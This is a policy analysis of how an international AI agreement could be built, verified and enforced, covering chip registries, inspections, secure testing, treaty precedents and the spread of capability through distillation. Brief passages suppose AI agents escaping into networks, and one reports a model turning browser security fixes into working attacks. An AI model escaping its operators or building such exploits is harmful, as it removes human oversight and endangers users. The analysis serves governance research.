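A hypothetical country exports $8 billion of AI products a year. If a market closes to it, it can sell half of the affected goods elsewhere, and each dollar of lost sales costs its economy 30 cents. If it stayed uncertified, the chip ban would cost it another $300 million a year. Certification would cost $300 million a year for a regulator, company testing and delays. If it joined, it would have to bar AI products from uncertified countries, and they would retaliate by barring its products.

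Suppose 75 percent of its AI exports go to certified countries. Staying out puts $6 billion of exports at risk, so it loses $3 billion in sales, or $900 million in income. With the chip ban, the total is $1.2 billion. Joining puts the other $2 billion of exports at risk, which costs $300 million, plus $300 million for certification. The country saves $600 million a year by joining. The result changes with the certified share of its market:

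| Share of its AI exports going to certified countries | Yearly cost of staying out | Yearly cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

Without the chip ban, the country would break even only if certified countries bought 62.5 percent of its exports. If the chip ban stayed in place and a fund like the Montreal Protocol's paid $200 million of the certification costs, that share would fall to about 42 percent. Funding can therefore replace some of the pressure, which should make the agreement easier to start and less resented.

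Governments have paid to recover access to markets. After the United States downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in 2010, Mexico invested $500 million in aviation and regained its rating in six months, an aviation expert told Mexico News Daily. That investment was for a single industry, but aviation mattered far more to Mexico than AI exports would to most mid-sized countries today.

### The same calculation for the United States and China

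Now suppose every country except the United States has joined, and American companies sell them $200 billion of AI products a year. On the same assumptions, a ban would cost the American economy $30 billion a year. If certification required only testing and reporting, and cost perhaps $5 billion, the American government would have good reason to join. But if the standard delayed the best American models, and the government valued the lost lead at $100 billion a year, it would stay out and accept the ban.

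The other countries might not impose the ban. Many of their companies have built products on American models, and replacing those models might cost $60 billion a year, twice the American loss. Excluding a mid-sized country would cost them far less. FATF's record fits this, since it has grey-listed G20 members such as Turkey and South Africa but never the United States or China.

China has a huge home market and less to lose from being shut out of foreign ones. The threat to withhold chips is also weaker because the United States already withholds many of them. The licensing rule of November 2026 applies to companies headquartered in China regardless of how well China regulates AI. Trager and colleagues propose making certification necessary for buying chips, but it would probably not be sufficient, because exporters would keep their other restrictions. China could therefore meet every standard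 and still receive no chips. To give China a real incentive, the United States would have to promise at least some sales in return for certification, which would conflict with its aim of preserving its lead.

Large countries do sometimes give in to trade pressure. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled illegal. The EU prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But the pressure worked within an agreement that the United States wanted to stay in. The case suggests that trade penalties might settle a narrow dispute with a member of the IAIO, but it gives much less reason to think they could force the United States to join.

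The big AI companies may be easier to influence than their governments. Apple, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy rules to keep access to European customers, although the United States had no such law. The IAIO scheme would make less use of this influence because it would certify only countries. If the United States stayed out, an American company that met every standard could not gain access on its own.

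Market access is therefore a poor way to recruit the two leaders. They would have to found the organisation because they wanted its standards. Trade pressure could then bring in other countries where developers might move to escape the rules.

### Standards that protect the leading companies

Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. A safety test that costs $20 million is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $30 million. The leading companies also know the most about frontier models, so regulators will ask for their advice and may end up with rules that suit those companies.

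The licence thresholds would exempt most small developers at first, but they need regular revision. DeepSeek-R1 had already passed the suggested limit by 2025. Control of the IAIO is harder to settle. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI so that the leading countries will take part. Other countries could fairly object that the leaders would then write the rules for their future competitors. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal votes to environmental, social and business groups, but the United States and China are unlikely to let a body structured this way decide which of their models may be sold abroad.

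### Software doesn't pass through customs

Customs officers can stop a container of chips, but they can't stop someone from downloading a model. A company in a certified country could run an open-weight model from an uncertified country on its own computers. The import ban would cover a car that engineers designed with that model, but the car would look like any other.

Members of the Montreal Protocol faced nearly the same problem. Article 4 required them to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 they concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. Barrett notes that they never adopted one, and that the treaty's other trade limits were enough without it.

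An AI agreement might not have this advantage, since much of AI's value lies in what people make with it. Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody records, which track timber from the forest to the shop, and digital marks that show where a file came from. Large companies might keep such records if their customers or auditors demanded them, but nobody could expect every small business that uses a free model to do the same.

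A narrower ban would be easier to enforce. Members could block commercial AI services from uncertified countries by acting against the data centres, app stores and payment companies those services need. They could also control chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. The ban would have to exclude most ordinary goods made with AI, and it would not stop free downloads.

### Would trade law allow the bans?

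Trager and colleagues think the trade ban would probably comply with WTO rules. These rules let a government restrict trade to protect life, health or its essential security interests, provided it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protectionism. They also favour measures based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply. If the security exception did not apply, a WTO panel might ask how important the ban's goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available.

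A ban on every product with uncertified AI somewhere in its supply chain could be hard to defend on the last two questions. The United States had similar trouble when it barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the aim but objected to how the United States applied the rule, partly because the rule shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets in the waters of uncertified countries. The United States made the rule more flexible, and the appeals body accepted it in 2001.

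An AI agreement could avoid this problem by admitting products from any company that proves it meets the standard, wherever it is based. That would also restore the incentive for careful companies in uncertified countries to meet the standard. The Montreal Protocol similarly let members trade with a non-member country that met the limits and supplied data to show it. But a country whose best companies can qualify on their own has less reason to regulate the others. The exception would also bring the IAIO or its members into direct contact with foreign laboratories, which the proposal is designed to avoid.

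Retaliation is probably a bigger danger than a lawsuit. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because it had too few judges, and a government that thinks a ban is unfair can impose one of its own.

### Certified at home, unregulated in the army

A country could meet every IAIO standard while its army trained a dangerous model that no regulator had seen. ICAO's audits have a similar gap, but a badly maintained bomber rarely endangers airline passengers in another country, whereas an escaped military AI agent could enter the same networks as a civilian one.

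The exclusion also weakens the reward for joining. Governments restrict chip exports largely because they fear military use, and a certificate that covers only civilian AI cannot address that fear. The United States could accept that China regulated its companies well and still refuse to sell it chips, because Chinese officials could later move the chips to a military data centre.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could keep a register of where advanced chips are and who owns them. Members could then agree to sell chips only for registered civilian sites, and suspend further sales if a large number disappeared from the register. This would not regulate military models or cover chips that a country already had. But a country that diverted many new chips would risk losing further supply, provided that someone could check where the chips were.

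## What can be verified when military sites are closed

A register of chips is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and some American officials doubt that any checks would work on China. In September David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, dismissed the idea of trusting China to keep AI commitments because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks was talking about a slowdown in the most advanced AI. That promise would be among the hardest to verify, and others are much easier.

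Verification depends heavily on how negotiators word the promise. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check.

### Six promises, from easy to hard

| Promise | Evidence of compliance | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | The policy | Everyone |
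| Run agreed tests | A record that links a test, a model and a result | The company, the tester and the national regulator |
| Report incidents | The reports, system logs and victims' own records | The company and its victims |
| Secure model weights | Audits and the results of practice break-ins | The company and its regulator |
| Stay below a training limit | Counts of chips and records of what they did | Chipmakers, data-centre owners and developers |
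| Avoid certain research | Code, experiment logs and what researchers say | The researchers and their employer |

A rival can check that a company has published a safety policy by reading its website, but this does not prove that the company follows the policy. Tests require more evidence because a company could run the wrong test or submit a different model from the one it sells. It is difficult to prove that every incident has been reported. Security is even harder to verify because a thief may leave no trace, and a detailed account of a laboratory's defences would help other thieves.

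A company can show that it kept a promise to run a test by producing evidence of the test. It is harder to show that a country kept a promise to stay below a training limit, because someone has to rule out a large training run anywhere in the country, including at undeclared sites.

National regulators would hold much of this evidence. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. The United States would still have to take their word for what they found, unless the two countries agreed on methods that both could trust.

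### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

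New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of this kind and classifies a chip registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The registry would have to include the chips China makes for itself.

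Somebody also has to confirm that the chips are where the registry lists them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for methods that the US government could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and measures the delay before the chip responds. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. However, somebody who controls the network can distort the delay, and a chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or on an isolated military network.

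Another method is to pick a chip at random and give its owner a day or two to deliver it to an embassy. The owner does not have to let anyone into the building, so even an army could in theory comply, but it would probably refuse to send out hardware that had processed secret data.

Companies have begun to use some of these tools. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. A bill before Congress would make all chipmakers track their advanced chips and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to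 curb China's access to AI chips*. These measures track American chips abroad, but an agreement would also have to cover chips inside the United States, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American company to report where those are.

### Inspecting data centres

Avellar and Grunewald rate visits to data centres as an established and highly effective method, though expensive and intrusive. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the owner's records and test whether the machines work. A 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro illustrates why testing matters. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and set out dummy servers with copied labels for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Video inspections cost less, but AI can now fake live video, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest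 that inspectors ask for unscripted actions on camera.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking data-centre designs for hidden rooms, installing cameras to detect tampering, and asking suppliers of other data-centre equipment where they have delivered it. None of these measures needs new science. Ansari also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

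Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Satellites are good at finding large ones. A data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, or other chips of equal power, draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out that someone could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

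### Measuring what the chips did

Even a perfect count of chips does not show how they are being used, because the same chips can run a model that answers customers' questions one day and train a new model the next.

Software can often distinguish AI training from other computing by its power use and network traffic. In tests at cooperative data centres it identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who tries to disguise the work. A meter inside the chip would measure the work more directly. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counter for finding faults, and it has little protection against tampering. Designs for a secure meter exist, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough data centres.

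A developer could also record each training run by saving copies of the model's weights at intervals and noting which data it used in between. An inspector would choose one interval, repeat that part of the training and check whether the result matched. The developer would not want to give a foreign inspector its weights, so one proposal is to repeat the training on neutral computers that both sides trust. Ansari rates these methods as still needing research because nobody has yet produced a version that is both provably secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

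*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world. Inspectors would still have to analyse the record, but neither of two rival states would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. This matters because a state could plausibly plant a flaw in a whole production run, even though it is unlikely to alter thousands of chips one by one.

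Ansari's main finding is that the methods that would be most useful for a treaty, such as secure meters and proofs of training, are mostly the least mature. Ansari expects them to take six to eight years or more. Physical inspection is the main exception. Ansari rated the methods alone, using only published work, so secret programmes may be further along. The delay also matters because governments can require new features in every advanced chip only while a few companies make all of those chips.

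### Testing a model without handing it over

Tests are in better shape. The tester needs to keep the questions secret from the company, and the company will not give the tester its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way round this that uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory:

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
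2. The company and the tester each check that this is the software they agreed to.
3. The company uploads its model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends out only the overall results and shuts down.

One trial of the method used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, and private questions from the industry group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. A trial two years earlier used only GPT-2, a model that was already public, and five rows of data.

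Both sides still have to trust that the chipmaker and the owner of the computers are not working together against them. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the computers. This trust would be harder to establish in a test between the United States and China, because American companies make the leading chips with enclaves. The pilot also used a small model, whereas the largest models require several chips at once. Ansari reported in April that enclaves on AI chips did not yet work across several chips. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure testing that is possible and what companies have put in place.

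A test in an enclave also does not show which model the company later sells. A regulator could check this without access to a military site by keeping a fingerprint of the tested weights and comparing it with that of the version on the company's servers.

### Insiders, spies and research

A ban on certain research would be the hardest promise to verify, because an experiment may need very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and no known method could find every cluster that small.

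Scher lists 28 ways to check for or discourage banned research. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and tell inspectors only whether it found a violation. It might miss one, and the inspectors would need to know it had seen all the code. Several employees from different departments could sign a statement that no banned work was under way, which would take little effort but would not stop someone determined to cheat. Inspectors could test new models for unexplained improvements. They could also look for banned methods in large training runs at known data centres, since people running a secret project would want to use the biggest clusters to scale up their discoveries.

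Human sources are probably the best way to discover a secret project. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and some of them may object to what they are asked to do. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, which would leave fewer people who could report a secret project.

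Spying is valuable for verifying a civilian agreement because it does not require permission to enter a site. Nuclear treaties from the 1970s onwards accepted that each side would watch the other with satellites and similar means, and prohibited interference with those means. An AI agreement could include the same clause. However, a government that catches a rival breaking the agreement through spying may be unable to prove it without revealing its source.

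### Eight proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for checking or enforcing international AI agreements, including the MIRI draft. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control. That requires inspectors to prevent violations on monitored chips, bring new chips under monitoring, and find undeclared existing chips.

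The proposals focus on monitored chips. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six would use satellites to find hidden sites, but two have no method for finding hidden chips. Four set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ in two others.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. If it fails, inspectors will monitor only the chips that governments choose to show them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider technical feasibility but not legal and political obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

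Under a military exclusion, inspectors may not ask what the excluded chips are used for, even if the building that houses them is visible in satellite images.

### What closed sites do to a training limit

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. The time a training run takes is:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips of that speed together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

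Suppose a country has a million of these chips and has agreed to ban civilian training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Its army keeps some of the chips at closed sites. The government is willing to wait up to 180 days for a model.

| Share of chips in closed sites | Chips | Days for a run of 10²⁷ operations | Largest run in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,894 | 0.06 × 10²⁷ |
| 5% | 50,000 | 579 | 0.3 × 10²⁷ |
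| 10% | 100,000 | 289 | 0.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 16% | 161,000 | 180 | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 25% | 250,000 | 116 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 50% | 500,000 | 58 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

Once the army has about 161,000 chips, the country could train a model larger than the limit allows its companies to build, even if every civilian data centre passed every inspection.

The stricter the limit on training runs, the fewer chips the army would need to break it. It would need only about 1,600 chips to exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and about 160 to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. This is why the draft, by Scher and colleagues, would allow nobody to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore depends on finding nearly every cluster in the world, and it could not work if military sites were excluded. As training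 methods improve, even fewer chips would be enough to match a given civilian model.

The cost of chips provides some protection for now. At the 2025 price in the MIRI paper, 161,000 chips would cost about $5 billion, more than six times the combined ceiling of the four contracts the Pentagon awarded in July 2025. But a government that took over a large AI company would get the chips at once.

The rival also has to guess which row of the table applies. Epoch AI could not link 22 percent of the world's frontier chips to a named owner. A gap of that size in this country's records would be about 220,000 chips, more than enough to make the limit ineffective. The rival might assume the worst and abandon the agreement even if the army had only 10,000 chips.

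### Repairing the count

Governments could cap the computing power at closed military sites. If each army were allowed 50,000 chips, for example, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 579 days. Inspectors could check the cap without entering the sites by subtracting the chips they had seen at civilian sites from the country's total. But a small error in the total would cause a large error in the remainder. If inspectors estimated the total at one million chips and that was 5 percent too low, the army could have 100,000 chips and finish the run in half the time. Inspectors would also have to watch companies destroy their broken chips. Otherwise, an army could secretly collect working chips that companies had written off as broken.

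Checks at the point of transfer would require less information, because inspectors would not need to know how many chips the army already had. They would count chips as they left a civilian data centre or factory for military use, to confirm declared handovers. If the army in the example started with none and took 10,000 a month, it would need about 16 months to reach 161,000, and the other side would have that long to object or prepare. The checks would give warning of a buildup but would not limit it, and they would miss chips from unmonitored factories.

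Keeping AI data centres apart from military sites would help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that no AI data centre should share a site with a sensitive military facility, because inspections there could leak secrets. It estimates that governments could arrange this in one or two years. Moving existing data centres would take longer, but the rule could apply to new ones immediately.

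The remaining option is to choose promises that can be checked without a total, such as testing models, reporting accidents and protecting weights. These checks are also the closest to ready. It would be sensible to add transfer checks, which could begin with large data centres and improve as the registry does. A cap should probably wait until both governments trust the registry, because a cap that neither can verify would give each a new reason to accuse the other of cheating.

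### What earlier inspectors caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have been good at checking what governments declare but much worse at finding what governments hide. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. It then began to assess everything it could learn about a country, including from outside sources. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. After the 2015 nuclear deal, they confirmed that Iran was complying, and that it initially kept complying after the United States left the deal in 2018.

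The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors stronger rights. Its inspection body, the OPCW, visits declared sites and oversees the destruction of weapons. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including military sites, at very short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. No member has used this power. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW established this and suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. Chemical attacks leave victims and residues as evidence, which AI inspectors would often lack.

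The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union belonged to it and still ran Biopreparat, a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. Western governments learned how large it was from two scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Since 1987 members have sent each other annual reports on their laboratories, but a government hiding a weapons programme can falsify its reports. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections. It argued that a country could still hide work at undeclared sites, and according to Wasil and colleagues it also worried about exposing companies' secrets.

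Across the three records, inspectors rarely discovered a secret programme by themselves. Exiles and defectors revealed the programmes, and inspectors turned their accusations into findings that other governments could act on. A civilian AI agreement that relied on inspections alone would probably miss a hidden project, whether or not it excluded military uses.

### Which of these does AI resemble?

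Large training runs most resemble nuclear power because they need expensive equipment that few companies can make, in buildings that are hard to hide. Tests of commercial models are closer to chemical inspections, because the work is done in a big industry of private companies that want to protect their secrets. Research on algorithms resembles biology, where a small laboratory can do dangerous work and the important product is knowledge.

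The nuclear comparison, the most popular among people who design AI agreements, fails in several places. Ansari points out that border detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, but chips give off no such signal. Model weights are even harder to control because a thief can copy them. Uranium has to go through a long industrial process before anyone can use it in a bomb, whereas a chip's owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work just by loading different software. The nuclear system also took decades to build.

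The biggest difference between nuclear inspections and inspections under a civilian AI agreement is legal. Most countries under nuclear inspection have promised not to build nuclear weapons at all, so an inspector who finds that uranium is missing has found a likely violation. A civilian AI agreement doesn't cover military uses, so missing chips may have been moved to a military base legally.

The better nuclear parallel for the United States and China is therefore their own status as recognised nuclear powers. Both volunteer civilian facilities for IAEA inspection, but nobody treats those inspections as evidence about the size of their arsenals. To limit their own arsenals, the United States and Russia had to open military bases to each other's inspectors under the START treaties. That access still depended on political relations, and Russia halted the inspections in 2022, during its war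 in Ukraine.

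## How the spread of AI capability limits an agreement

A limit on AI becomes outdated much faster than a limit on nuclear warheads, because AI capability spreads from the leaders to everyone else through research, cheaper chips, open weights, copying and theft. The warheads that the START treaties limited were about as dangerous when the treaties ended as when they began. An AI agreement could cover every developer that matters when governments sign it but miss several two years later.

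### Better algorithms and more chips

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power a developer needs each year to train a model of the same ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found yearly reductions by a factor of 16 to 60 among models from 2023 to 2025, far above the factor of 3 that an older study found for 2012 to 2023. The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and because a developer can tune a model to a popular test without making it more useful. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than algorithms, but either kind of progress lets a smaller cluster do the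 same work, so the source hardly matters for a treaty.

Small developers may gain less from algorithmic progress than these averages suggest. Earlier research estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the gain could be as little as 20-fold for training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations. This is only mildly reassuring, because a single H100 can perform that many operations in about ten seconds, and a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips would work at a far larger scale.

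Chips are also getting better and more plentiful. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So fewer developers can train the most advanced models, even as last year's level of capability becomes cheap to reach.

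### Open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model does not have to train one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones, but the lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

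The lag in cyber skills was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). In another Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

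Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. This doesn't quite prove Amodei wrong, since the benchmarks weren't specific to cyber skills and Epoch AI's October figure for the gap is at the low end of his range. But a six-month lead is short compared with the time governments take to negotiate an international agreement.

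### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards, so a safety test of the teacher does not show whether the student is safe.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that, according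 to the agencies, they also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. In February, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is mainly about fraudulent access and violations of terms of service that restrict using a model's answers to build a competitor.

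Sources disagree about how much distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, has helped China narrow its AI gap with the US. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model from Alibaba. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but they don't establish how much it contributed to any leading model.

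The two governments discussed the issue at a July meeting in Chengdu, where Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

### Theft

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once. The American accusations of September concern models' answers, which are much less valuable than weights. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A successful theft of weights might never become public, so the lack of a famous case is weak evidence that laboratories are secure.

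### Few can train a frontier model, but many can use one

Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

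Further training to adapt a finished model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it originally, as Ansari notes. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Chip controls still slow developers that trail the leaders. Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November 2026, may slip into 2027 because of the new American rule on remote computing, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person who knows Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Kyle Chan told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they affect the final refinement of a model, while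 the remote computing rule affects the large training runs behind new flagships. How long either effect lasts depends partly on Huawei's chips. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

This contrast should determine who has to do what. A few producers can carry the duties that apply before a model leaves the laboratory:

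- testing it for dangerous abilities;
- protecting its weights;
- reporting accidents during training and testing;
- deciding whether it is safe to publish the weights.

The last duty needs the most care because nobody can reverse a mistake.

Duties that apply after a model's release require many more countries to take part. Police have to pursue criminals who use an open-weight model, whatever country they live in, and companies that run AI agents have to report it when one escapes. The Firefox experiment suggests another duty, to get security fixes to users faster. That duty falls on software makers, most of which will never train a frontier model.

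If a leading laboratory discovers a dangerous capability in its newest model, open-weight models may have it about half a year later. An agreement could require the laboratory's government to warn other countries promptly, including those without frontier developers, so that they could use those months to repair their systems. The warning could name the capability without explaining how to reproduce it.

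### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Regulators often use computing power to decide which models a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the operations used in training, with a fixed value and calls for scrutiny of whoever exceeds it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

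The EU's training-compute threshold would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, a more capable model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148. That 22-point gap is large, since 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147, almost the same as Kimi K2.5, and may have taken 86 times as much computing power to train, although that estimate is speculative.

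The same problem will grow in the next few years. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today, and negotiators set the threshold there. Under the assumptions used earlier for military sites, about 1,600 H100s could do that much training in 180 days. The next table shows what the same ability would take two years later, using Epoch AI's best guess and both ends of its range.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 180 days |
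|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 400 |
| 10 times | 10²³ | About 16 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²¹ | 1 |

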